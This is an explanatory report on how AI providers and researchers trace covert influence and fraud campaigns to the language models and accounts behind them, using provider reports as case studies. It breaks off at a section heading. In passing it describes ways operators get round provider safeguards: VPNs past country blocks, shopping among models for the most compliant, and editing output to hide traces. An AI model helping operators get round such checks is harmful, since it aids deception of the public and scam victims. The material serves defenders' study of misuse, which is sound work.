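# Attributing Online Influence and Fraud Operations to the AI Models Behind Them

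## What does it mean to attribute a campaign to an AI model?

Attribution means establishing where something came from. Security researchers attribute hacking and covert propaganda to the people responsible. Many of those people now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to write posts, translate messages and build their tools. Investigators therefore try to establish which model a campaign used, and whether knowing the model can help them find whoever used it.

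An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who creates a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and has them all push the same political view for a week. A fraud operation is an organised attempt to take money or data from people by deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several types, including romance scams, in which the victim sends money to a partner who does not exist, and "task" scams, in which the victim pays to unlock earnings that do not exist.

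The operator is the person or group that runs a campaign day to day. The sponsor is the state, company or person that orders or pays for it. Sometimes they are the same, but a sponsor who hires an advertising agency to run the campaign can more easily deny involvement.

AI companies began to report publicly on such users in February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had worked with Microsoft to close the accounts of five groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups were hackers who mostly wanted research, translation and help with code. That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five influence campaigns. STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran one of them. OpenAI gave that campaign a separate nickname, Zero Zeno, because "technically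 we disrupted the activity, not the company".

### The levels of attribution

Suppose fifty accounts on X post comments against a wind farm shortly before a coastal town votes on it. No two comments match word for word, but they make the same complaints in the same order, and all fifty accounts are three weeks old. An investigator could ask seven questions about them.

| Question | Possible finding | What remains open |
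|---|---|---|
| AI or human? | A model wrote most of the comments | Which of the many models available |
| Which lab? | The style resembles that of Lab A's models | Which of Lab A's products, or whether another lab trained its model on Lab A's output |
| Which model family? | Lab A's cheaper line of models | Which version |
| Which exact model? | The version released in spring | Which of its users |
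| Which account? | One that a customer opened in March | Who typed the prompts |
| Which operator? | A marketing firm abroad | Who paid the firm |
| Which sponsor? | A rival energy company | Who in the company knew |

An investigator can be right about any row and still have no evidence for the next. Knowing the exact model would still leave every customer of Lab A under suspicion, perhaps including the mayor who wants the wind farm. Identifying the account doesn't establish who used it, because colleagues may share the login or a thief may be using it. Anthropic describes attackers who ran operations for about three weeks on an access key stolen from another organisation.

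Investigators also don't have to work down the table in order. If Lab A finds the comments in its own logs, it learns the account and the exact model at once and doesn't need to study style. Police who raid the marketing firm might find invoices to the energy company but nothing about which model the staff used.

Investigators can often identify who ran a campaign but not who sponsored it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites took different political sides for different audiences, and Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned them. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found one man who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news in favour of the Awami League, then out of power. It found no proof that the party had directed or paid him. The content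 served the party's interests, which is some evidence of a link, but an enthusiast working alone would have produced the same content.

The answer can differ between accounts in a single investigation, as OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows. OpenAI judged that the operators of one group of accounts were likely staff of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. A second group used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. OpenAI also tied a further set of X accounts to the second group because they reposted its material and joined in on the same posts, even though none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

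Analysts of state propaganda divide the last two levels more finely. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) lists four degrees of precision. The first identifies only the country from which people ran the operation. The second identifies an organisation without showing that the government approved, and the third ties that organisation to a government, for instance through a procurement contract. The fourth and most precise names the individuals and the authority they worked under. The study also adapts Jason Healey's ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. A government near one end of the scale merely ignores an operation that suits it. Further along, it encourages, shapes, coordinates or orders the work of outsiders, and at the far end its own staff carry out the operation. A phrase like "Russian operation" could describe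 almost any point on that scale.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In a simplified example, after "The wind farm will ruin our", a model might give "view" a probability of 50%, "coast" 30% and "town" 20%. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them with almost no chance of being drawn.

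A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the chance of "view" rises from 50% to about 66%, and as T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) used one model to grade the output of other models in *InfoOps Bench*, and they set the grader's temperature to 0 so that the same response would get nearly the same score each time.

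Several methods of attribution rest on this procedure. Training fixes the probabilities, so a model leans towards certain words and constructions across thousands of texts, and those leanings are what people mean by its style. A watermark is a small, deliberate bias in the draws that someone with the right key can detect later. The randomness matters too. One prompt can yield fifty differently worded comments, so variety in wording is poor evidence that fifty people wrote them. And a long text is very unlikely to come out the same way twice. If each of 40 tokens had a probability of one half, the chance of drawing the identical comment again from the same prompt would be one half multiplied by itself 40 times, or about one in a trillion. (Short stock phrases, and text from a model at a very low temperature, do recur.)

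### Closed models, open-weight models and self-hosting

How much an investigator can learn depends heavily on where the model runs. People can use a closed model only through its provider or a licensed host, so every prompt passes through a company that can keep a record of it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's output, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. An operator who runs the model on owned or rented machines is self-hosting. In that case, the developer can't see how the model is used and has no account to close. An operator can also rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, which may hold records that the developer lacks.

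Operators have reason to try several models, because some comply with harmful requests far more often than others. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models from eight providers to write social media posts supporting claims drawn from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. The share of responses that neither kept the harmful claim intact nor made it worse ranged from 9.3% for the most compliant model to 91.0% for the most resistant.

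OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had been asking for help with status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". One report described teams in the user's province experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it knew of the claimed self-hosting only because the user had asked a closed model to polish the reports.

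Operators may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found fraudulent resellers who advertised cheap access to Claude and secretly passed their customers' requests to a different model. A customer who later confessed to running a campaign on Claude would have named the wrong model without knowing it.

### What a model does in a campaign

A model described as "behind" a campaign may have written what the public read, as the phrase suggests, or it may mainly have translated existing arguments. In one case from early 2026, a user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar generated a batch of seven tweets with a single ChatGPT prompt, and OpenAI matched six tweets from six different X accounts to that batch. By contrast, a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, used ChatGPT to translate existing Russian articles into Argentinian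 Spanish.

Other uses leave little or nothing for the public to see. Anthropic found that a firm in Istanbul had used Claude to build software, including dashboards that tracked views and likes, for a network of about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draw up employment contracts and score the articles that staff wrote. An investigator who studied only the public posts could not detect this kind of help.

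A model can also appear in the records of an operation it did not help carry out. In October 2025, the user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI investigated and found hashtags and memes that matched the report, but none appeared to come from its own models. As far as OpenAI could see, ChatGPT's only part in the campaign was editing the report.

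Dark Clark, a Russian operation that OpenAI named and exposed in October 2026, was similar. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. They ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. A test for AI text on the centre's publications could correctly have come back negative, even though ChatGPT accounts held a running record of the operation.

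Campaigns also use more than one model. One operator who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT also asked it for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. A useful attribution therefore identifies the task as well as the model, and even then it may cover only one provider's share of the work.

### Evidence and confidence

Analysts were attributing influence operations long before language models came into use, and they still rely mainly on the methods they developed then to identify operators and sponsors. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) summarizes these methods. It adapts a 2022 framework by James Pamment and Victoria Smith and sorts evidence into three categories.

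Technical evidence includes who registered a website, which network addresses its owners used and who paid whom. Behavioural evidence includes when accounts post, what they share and which other accounts they amplify. Contextual evidence comes from the content and the politics around it, such as the language used and who stands to benefit. Some evidence in each category is open to anyone. The rest is proprietary, meaning that a platform or other company holds it, as with an account's sign-up details. Smith and colleagues add classified intelligence as a source, and a legal and ethical check on whether to assign blame publicly.

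Most clues are weak evidence on their own. Smith and colleagues examine a Russian website that spread a false story about Ukrainian children. Its registration named only a "Private Person", it shared a network address with some 1,700 other sites, and it used free security certificates that require no proof of identity. Many harmless websites share these features. The clues became stronger evidence when combined with each other and with public reporting that already connected the site to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Contextual evidence can also mislead. Several countries may want the same outcome, and Microsoft warns of "false flag" operations that one country designs to look like another's.

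Microsoft's January 2023 scheme does not mention language models, but the traces these models leave fit into it fairly easily. A provider's record of prompts is proprietary technical evidence. The style of a text is one of the linguistic markers that Microsoft lists as contextual evidence. AI also weakens this kind of evidence, because clumsy phrasing used to hint at an operator's native language, and OpenAI observed in 2024 that its models let operators post with fewer language errors.

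The evidence is nearly always incomplete, so analysts state how confident they are in their conclusions. Microsoft uses three grades of confidence, borrowed from American intelligence practice. High confidence generally means that the information is good and the judgement is solid, though it may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary to support firm conclusions. These grades describe the evidence, while words like "likely" describe the chance that the conclusion is true. Some governments assign numbers to these words. On the British government's scale, as Smith and colleagues report it, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%.

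OpenAI does not assign percentages to terms such as "likely". It says that a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men "very likely originated in Cambodia", and that the account behind the African articles "likely originated in Russia". Both statements name a country, which is much less specific than naming a sponsor. "Consistent with" is weaker still, because it means only that the evidence fits one explanation and may fit others equally well. For example, the user with links to Chinese law enforcement described a scheme to spread a rumour that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. OpenAI found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary for him in August 2023, the same month the rumour spread, according to Voice of America's Chinese service. Despite the close match, OpenAI declined to attribute the account to any specific operation.

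## How does an AI provider link a campaign to accounts on its service?

An AI provider has records that no outside investigator can see, including what its customers typed and what the model wrote back. These records, together with times of use, network addresses, payments and sign-up details, make up an account's telemetry. They let a provider start from an account and look for the posts, while most investigators have to start from suspicious posts and infer the model.

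OpenAI and Anthropic describe their investigations mainly through case studies, so an outsider has to infer the procedure from them. Both companies describe some of the prompts they read and show published posts that match a model's output. They say much less about which records they used to group accounts, and almost nothing about how their detection systems work.

### The first lead

Some investigations begin with an automated alert. Anthropic says it has trained its systems to detect signs that a customer is planning a campaign, choosing its targets or writing its material. It does not say what the signs are or how often they point to an innocent customer. Other investigations begin with a tip. OpenAI investigated the articles about African politics, an operation it named "No Bell", after a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook. OpenAI does not say what Meta sent, but if the lead included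 posts, OpenAI could have searched its logs for the same text.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers nine influence cases and gives the origin of each.

| Campaign | First lead | Scale | Who ran it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | One account; daily broadcasts on 98.9 FM | A local coordinator for Politology, a Russian influence organisation |
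| Fake news sites for audiences on six continents | Existing investigations in the region | About 70 sites and more than 250 commenting accounts | LKM Company in France; customers unknown |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Internal detections | About 1,000 fake X accounts; data on all 222 constituencies | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul |
| Russian state media | Internal detections | Four accounts | People producing material for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT |
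| Iranian propaganda planning | Internal investigations | Three accounts | People working in or for three state propaganda institutions |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | Internal investigations | 29 accounts; at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | One person in Gaibandha District; no proof of party backing |
| Iranian opposition in exile | Internal investigations | More than 500 social media channels scraped | People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK); central control unverified |
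| Political tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of exactly 50 tweets | One unidentified person |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigations | About 300 fake influencer accounts | One person, linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates |

The label "internal investigations" is vague about how an investigation began. The trigger could have been an alert, a news story or staff recognising a returning customer.

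Anthropic argues that it has an advantage over social media companies, which usually see an operation only once its content is circulating. Operators plan and write with Claude beforehand, so Anthropic may see a campaign while they are still building it, and it says this often lets it act before the campaign launches. The nine cases are poor examples of this, because in all of them the operators had already made something public. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it acted at least two months after the vote. LKM's sites were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025, at least eleven weeks before Anthropic acted.

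But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a campaign it stopped at the planning stage would leave less to write about. Its claim may well be true of unpublished cases. It also reports that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, but weak campaigns would explain that just as well as early bans.

### Grouping the accounts

One operator may use many accounts, so investigators look for features that accounts share with each other or with a known group. In an unusually specific example, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that, according to earlier reports, had also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. The link is strong because few people normally control the same mailbox.

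Most of the signals that providers publish are weaker. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. Operators in those countries get around these restrictions with virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay their traffic through a server elsewhere. The provider then sees that server's address, which many unrelated customers may share.

Language and working hours can provide partial evidence of where users are. In a case that OpenAI called "Silver Lining Playbook", users drafted emails to American officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, but they wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland and worked mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI judged that the accounts likely originated in China. Those two clues alone could not have established that, because people in Singapore also use simplified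 characters and share China's time zone.

Prompts can link accounts in distant countries. OpenAI gave the name "Trolling Stone" to a campaign in Argentina that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader. Some of its fake accounts complained under music posts by the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had written about him. Parts of the campaign very likely originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and other parts likely in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan wrote in English, and the others wrote mainly in Russian.

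These users were producing material for the same cause and the same Facebook Pages, though their locations and languages alone could have suggested separate groups. The user in Pakistan also asked ChatGPT for help with a set of instructions requiring each fake account to post 20 times a day. A Russian-speaking user asked it to translate a second set into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

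The accounts in the MEK case shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic connected them through a shared AI agent, a program built on Claude that carried out tasks and kept its instructions in files between sessions. The same playbook appeared in every workspace. Anthropic also found that at least four of the people running the campaign worked for official media of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the MEK's political front. Unrelated customers who had bought the same template from one supplier would be unlikely to have that in common.

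### Reading the prompts

Prompts sometimes reveal why someone wrote a post, which the post itself rarely does. One "No Bell" article argued that the president of Angola should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that its purpose was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The same user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and detailed edits, which they attributed to their manager. From this, OpenAI could tell that the user probably had a supervisor who read Russian, but not who that person was.

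Operators who try to hide can also reveal who they are while using the service. The Iranian users in Anthropic's report registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, but repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job. Some of the documents they produced had their institution's name in the footer. Anthropic checked several of these identities against public sources.

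Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to Emirati officials with high confidence, relying heavily on a file of standing instructions that the operator reused across hundreds of sessions. The file described a coordinated operation to dismantle the Brotherhood worldwide and named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator also had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and told it not to mention the Emirates in either speech. The published evidence seems weaker than "high confidence" suggests, because a contractor hoping to impress officials might also address reports to them. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence.

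Prompts can also contain boasts and sales talk. The Istanbul firm's dashboard listed millions of views for one senior Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. A user linked to Rybar, the Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT to edit plans for covert campaigns in Africa, and the most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. The user hoped to sell these campaigns but perhaps never did.

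### Output matching

The most direct way to tie an account to a campaign is output matching, which means finding text or images from the provider's logs in public posts. In the Rybar case, for example, which OpenAI named "Fish Food", the company matched tweets from a batch of seven in its logs to posts on six X accounts, none of which had any declared connection to Rybar.

Six matches from one batch are much stronger evidence than a single match. With a single match, the ChatGPT user might have copied a stranger's post and asked for an edit. When six different texts from one private response appear on six accounts, someone who had the response almost certainly passed them on. OpenAI also matched four Telegram posts to another batch. Two of these posts quoted another of the four, so what looked like an exchange between several people came from one user's ChatGPT account.

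One of the tweets, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, and another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. From this rough comparison, OpenAI inferred that an account's following probably affected reach more than the use of AI to write the text.

Timing helps establish that the text went from the model to the public. In "Trolling Stone", a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online on 27 October under an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist's name. If the article had appeared first, the user might only have been reading it. The published text doesn't have to match the model's output exactly. Operators sometimes removed dashes before publishing, and in one "No Bell" article on a Ghanaian site this left a garbled sentence.

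Anthropic used the same method on Russian state media. A post on X by Sputnik Africa matched Claude's text exactly. In the Moldovan case, a Telegram post with about 2,000 views also matched exactly. Anthropic found no other exact matches for the Telegram post, although the news agency RIA Novosti ran headlines with slight variations. Headlines about the same event often resemble each other, so these are much weaker evidence than the exact match. An employee of a state-owned outlet used another of the accounts to write captions and scripts for live television, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one piece aired. It could not determine what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

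Images can link accounts too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. One of them generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. The logos led investigators to channels that had no obvious connection with the institute, although some occasionally shared its posts.

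### Checking against outside evidence

Anthropic says it can no longer observe an operation directly once it is live. It then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. OpenAI's cases follow a similar pattern, and some of the outside evidence is quite good.

Facebook, for instance, sometimes shows the countries from which people manage a Page. "Trolling Stone" used six Pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, all registered on 14 or 15 October 2025. Four of them showed locations in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, the same three countries where OpenAI judged that the operation's users were very likely based. The two companies hold separate records, so the match is some evidence, though an operator who used the same VPN for both services could mislead both companies.

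In "No Bell", many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. It found 53 articles with his byline and a photograph that also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. One of the Facebook Pages, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from a supplier.

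The public evidence on LKM's fake news sites is mostly technical. The agency registered the domains from France within ten weeks and ran the sites from a single deployment (a shared hosting set-up). On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so other companies can look for it.

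Much of an operation can lie outside the provider's logs, as in the case of the Burke Institute. OpenAI began with AI-generated social media posts and followed them to the institute's website, where none of the articles came from OpenAI's models. It checked 36 of them and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One of the institute's texts referred to what Germans call the traffic-light coalition as the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Only a machine translating from a Slavic language would be likely to leave that word in.

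The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the institute disputed *Le Monde*'s reporting on the findings in a statement that no named person signed. The statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute, even though the institute's website still claimed the partnership.

Investigators then have to decide how much the evidence supports. A provider can grade the parts of one campaign separately, as OpenAI did in "Trolling Stone", where it rated three countries "very likely" and two only "likely". Neither company normally explains how it gets from the evidence to the grade. Readers learn that OpenAI considered Pakistan very likely and that one Page's managers were there, but not how much weight OpenAI gave the network addresses.

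### When the model mostly writes the reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that used ChatGPT very differently. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", used it mainly for internal reports, but OpenAI's account also has a heading for "Creating fakes".

The fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They included forged documents presented as leaks and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of these circulated online, and that fact-checkers and officials responded publicly to some of the false claims. So ChatGPT contributed to what the public saw and heard, but calling it the model behind the campaign would exaggerate its part. It would be more accurate to say that people ran a mostly conventional operation and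 used ChatGPT to document it and forge some material.

Investigators have to read the operators' reports sceptically. In the most far-reaching episode, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

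According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads, and had never before disrupted one at that level. The Peruvian coverage confirms that an event happened. NPR reports that the claim that the operators caused it comes from the operators' own reports, and that OpenAI found they had taken credit for other events they were not responsible for. That gives some reason to doubt the claim, although OpenAI accepted that the Russian fake had fed tensions between Ukrainians and Poles.

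OpenAI said the evidence suggested connections between "Dark Clark" and Politology, which Antoniuk describes as a reported successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but it did not attribute "Dark Clark" to a specific group. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had linked an operator in the Central African Republic to the same organisation. The two providers named Politology in cases on different continents, but they may have drawn on the same public reporting about it, in which case their findings support each other less than they seem to.

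In the Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", ChatGPT contributed much more to the published material. The operators invented seven journalists and used the model to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets. They dated from July 2025 to October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, but these attracted little attention.

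Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled more to do this a few years earlier. He said the Russians used AI as a shortcut, which helped get them caught.

### Bans and shared findings

Once investigators reach a conclusion, the provider bans the accounts and usually shares information about them. Anthropic says it also builds new detections from the behaviour it has seen. It expects to need these in the Bangladesh case because it thinks the operator will try to open new accounts.

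Findings shared by one provider can start an investigation at another. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its service after earlier enforcement, and this led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets. Anthropic's findings have also helped OpenAI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation Anthropic had exposed to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credits Anthropic's detailed reporting with making the connection possible.

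### What Google can add

Google runs YouTube, Gmail and the blogging service Blogger as well as the Gemini models. Its threat intelligence group already tracks hackers and propagandists across the company's products and publishes reports on how they use Gemini. An investigator there can therefore compare a Gemini account with activity on Google's other services. OpenAI and Anthropic lack this advantage, and an investigator at Anthropic has to search the open web or ask another company.

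In the Bangladeshi case, the operator's program had Claude write false stories in fixed batches, and a second script uploaded the finished videos to YouTube on a schedule. Anthropic could read the stories and the scripts. It saw matching videos on several channels but could not identify the channels that had published the full output. If the operator had written the stories with Gemini, Google would have held both the prompts and the upload records, and it might have found the channels within its own systems.

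This would not have solved every case. The "No Bell" operator, who used Gemini as well as ChatGPT, asked ChatGPT to alter a picture that seemed to have come from Gemini. The altered picture became the banner of a Facebook Page. Google may have a record of the original image, and OpenAI has a record of the alteration, but only Meta can see who uploaded the banner.

### What account telemetry cannot show

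A provider can often match text generated on its service to public posts without knowing how the text got there. In "Fish Food", OpenAI could not confirm how the comments had reached the accounts on X and Telegram. The user may have controlled the accounts, sent the texts to colleagues or sold them to a customer. Some of the accounts also posted material that had not come from OpenAI's models. In "Trolling Stone", OpenAI similarly could not establish how regional news outlets in Argentina had come to accept some of the operation's articles.

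A provider also cannot see which other models an operator used, unless the operator mentions them or uploads their work. The Bangladeshi program had Claude write at least 1,500 prompts for images, which Claude could not produce. Anthropic concluded that the operator had probably used the prompts with another company's model but did not say which one. OpenAI could rule out its own models for the Burke Institute's articles, but it could not tell from its logs whether another model had written or translated any of them.

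The provider often cannot identify the sponsor either. OpenAI thought "Bogus Bylines" looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm or a client. In the Burke case, OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute in article submissions and at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

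Anthropic could not identify the organisation behind the Kenyan tweets, which praised a government minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and attacked the opposition. That content suggests a sponsor in the ruling coalition, and Anthropic called the link plausible. But it also found that the same person had used the same template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan shops. This suggests a marketer for hire, whose client could have been anyone who wanted to please the minister.

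## How are fraud operations traced to a model?

Propagandists want many people to see what they write, but scammers send most of their text to one person at a time, over WhatsApp, Telegram or SMS. An outside investigator might find a romance scam's advertisement and fake dating profile, but not the weeks of messages that persuaded the victim to pay. That leaves little public text to match against a provider's logs or to analyse for style.

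Some fraud victims keep the messages, go to the police and can show where their money went. Police and banks can follow a payment without knowing anything about the model. Linking payments to prompts is harder, because investigators can't tell from a bank transfer who or what wrote the message that led to it, or from a prompt whether anyone paid.

### Both sides of a private conversation

Scammers often don't share a language with their victims, so they use AI models to translate, which lets providers see some of these private conversations. OpenAI's lead scams investigator, Jack Stubbs, says in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that basic translation is the misuse his company sees most from scammers. In "Wrong Number", an operation that offered high pay for trivial tasks, the accounts typically alternated between translating a target's message into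 Chinese and translating the reply. OpenAI therefore had both sides of chats that took place on other companies' services.

To match its logs to a scam, a provider needs a copy of what the victims received. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers who sent bulk text messages to American numbers and happened to reach one of OpenAI's own investigators. The texts invited people to WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen accounts discussed investing. One posed as an expert and the rest as investors with varying degrees of confidence. OpenAI found in its logs that the scammers had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block, which a victim who saw only the group could not have known.

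Outside researchers can also collect text that would otherwise stay private by talking to scammers themselves. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system for holding these conversations. To connect the text to an account, the researchers would still need a provider to search its logs for it.

### "Date Bait"

OpenAI's most detailed fraud case is "Date Bait", a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer of its API (application programming interface), which lets customers' own software send requests to a model. The agency's staff typed into ChatGPT by hand, while the API customer automated part of the conversation.

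OpenAI divides scams into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). "Date Bait" left different evidence at each stage.

| Stage | What the scammers did | Evidence at OpenAI | Evidence likely to be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping: advertising | Bought social media ads for "Klub Romantis", using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts" | Advertising text and a logo | The advertiser's account and payments |
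| Ping: reception | Had a chatbot pose as a flirtatious receptionist and send targets to Telegram with a tracking link and promo code | The receptionist's instructions | Clicks on the link; Telegram accounts |
| Zing | Led targets to sham dating platforms, then passed them to a human "mentor" who set them paid "tasks" | Messages written or translated with ChatGPT; a picture of a receptionist | The full chats; early payments |
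| Sting | Invented further fees, took a last large payment and blocked the victim | Messages pasted into ChatGPT; a letter demanding money | Bank and digital wallet records |
| Office work | Tracked staff and victims | Daily status reports; analysis of accounts | The scammers' own files |

The office work is the most useful to an investigator. The status reports listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much to aim for in the final payment. Police with a victim's bank statement or Telegram chat could look for the same person in the status reports and so connect a real loss to particular OpenAI accounts, though OpenAI does not describe anyone doing this.

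Without that step, the losses are uncertain. A "kill" value is a target, and a supervisor might set it optimistically. The scammers' inputs suggested that they dealt with hundreds of people at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. It still describes the operation as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", a rate that is hard to infer from the number of people the scammers were talking to. The amounts also need checking, because OpenAI's caption to the letter converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, when it was worth roughly $1,200 at early 2026 exchange rates.

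OpenAI was more confident that the scammers were in Cambodia. A few users had identified themselves as scam workers there, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI did not name the people in charge.

Payments were also hard to confirm in other cases. In an earlier romance scam, OpenAI read conversations that mentioned transactions worth thousands of dollars but could not see whether those transactions took place. In a "task" scam, OpenAI drew on online reports, which suggested that at least some victims had paid.

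### "False Witness"

Public warnings can fill part of that gap. In "False Witness", another operation that very likely originated in Cambodia, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms, translate messages to and from targets, and forge documents such as a New York State Bar Association membership card. They claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and said victims would owe nothing until they had all their money back, but then demanded fees in advance.

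OpenAI could check much of this using public information. The firms had no state bar licences, some of their street addresses did not appear to exist, and the same "attorneys" turned up at several firms. One website posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

The real FBI had warned about fake law firms in August 2025. It listed warning signs such as forged letterheads, supposed partnerships with government agencies, and lawyers who refuse to appear on camera. It also warned that the scammers may know the exact amounts and dates of a victim's earlier transfers. A language model could not have supplied those details, so they probably came from whoever ran or recorded the earlier fraud. Investigators could follow that lead without knowing which model wrote the messages.

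An earlier FBI alert put reported losses to fake law firms at more than $9.9 million between February 2023 and February 2024. OpenAI presents the 2025 warning as being about this scam, but the warning names no firms and does not mention AI. It is good evidence that people were losing money to schemes like "False Witness", but it can't show how much of the money, if any, went to the people behind the ChatGPT accounts.

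### The person at the keyboard

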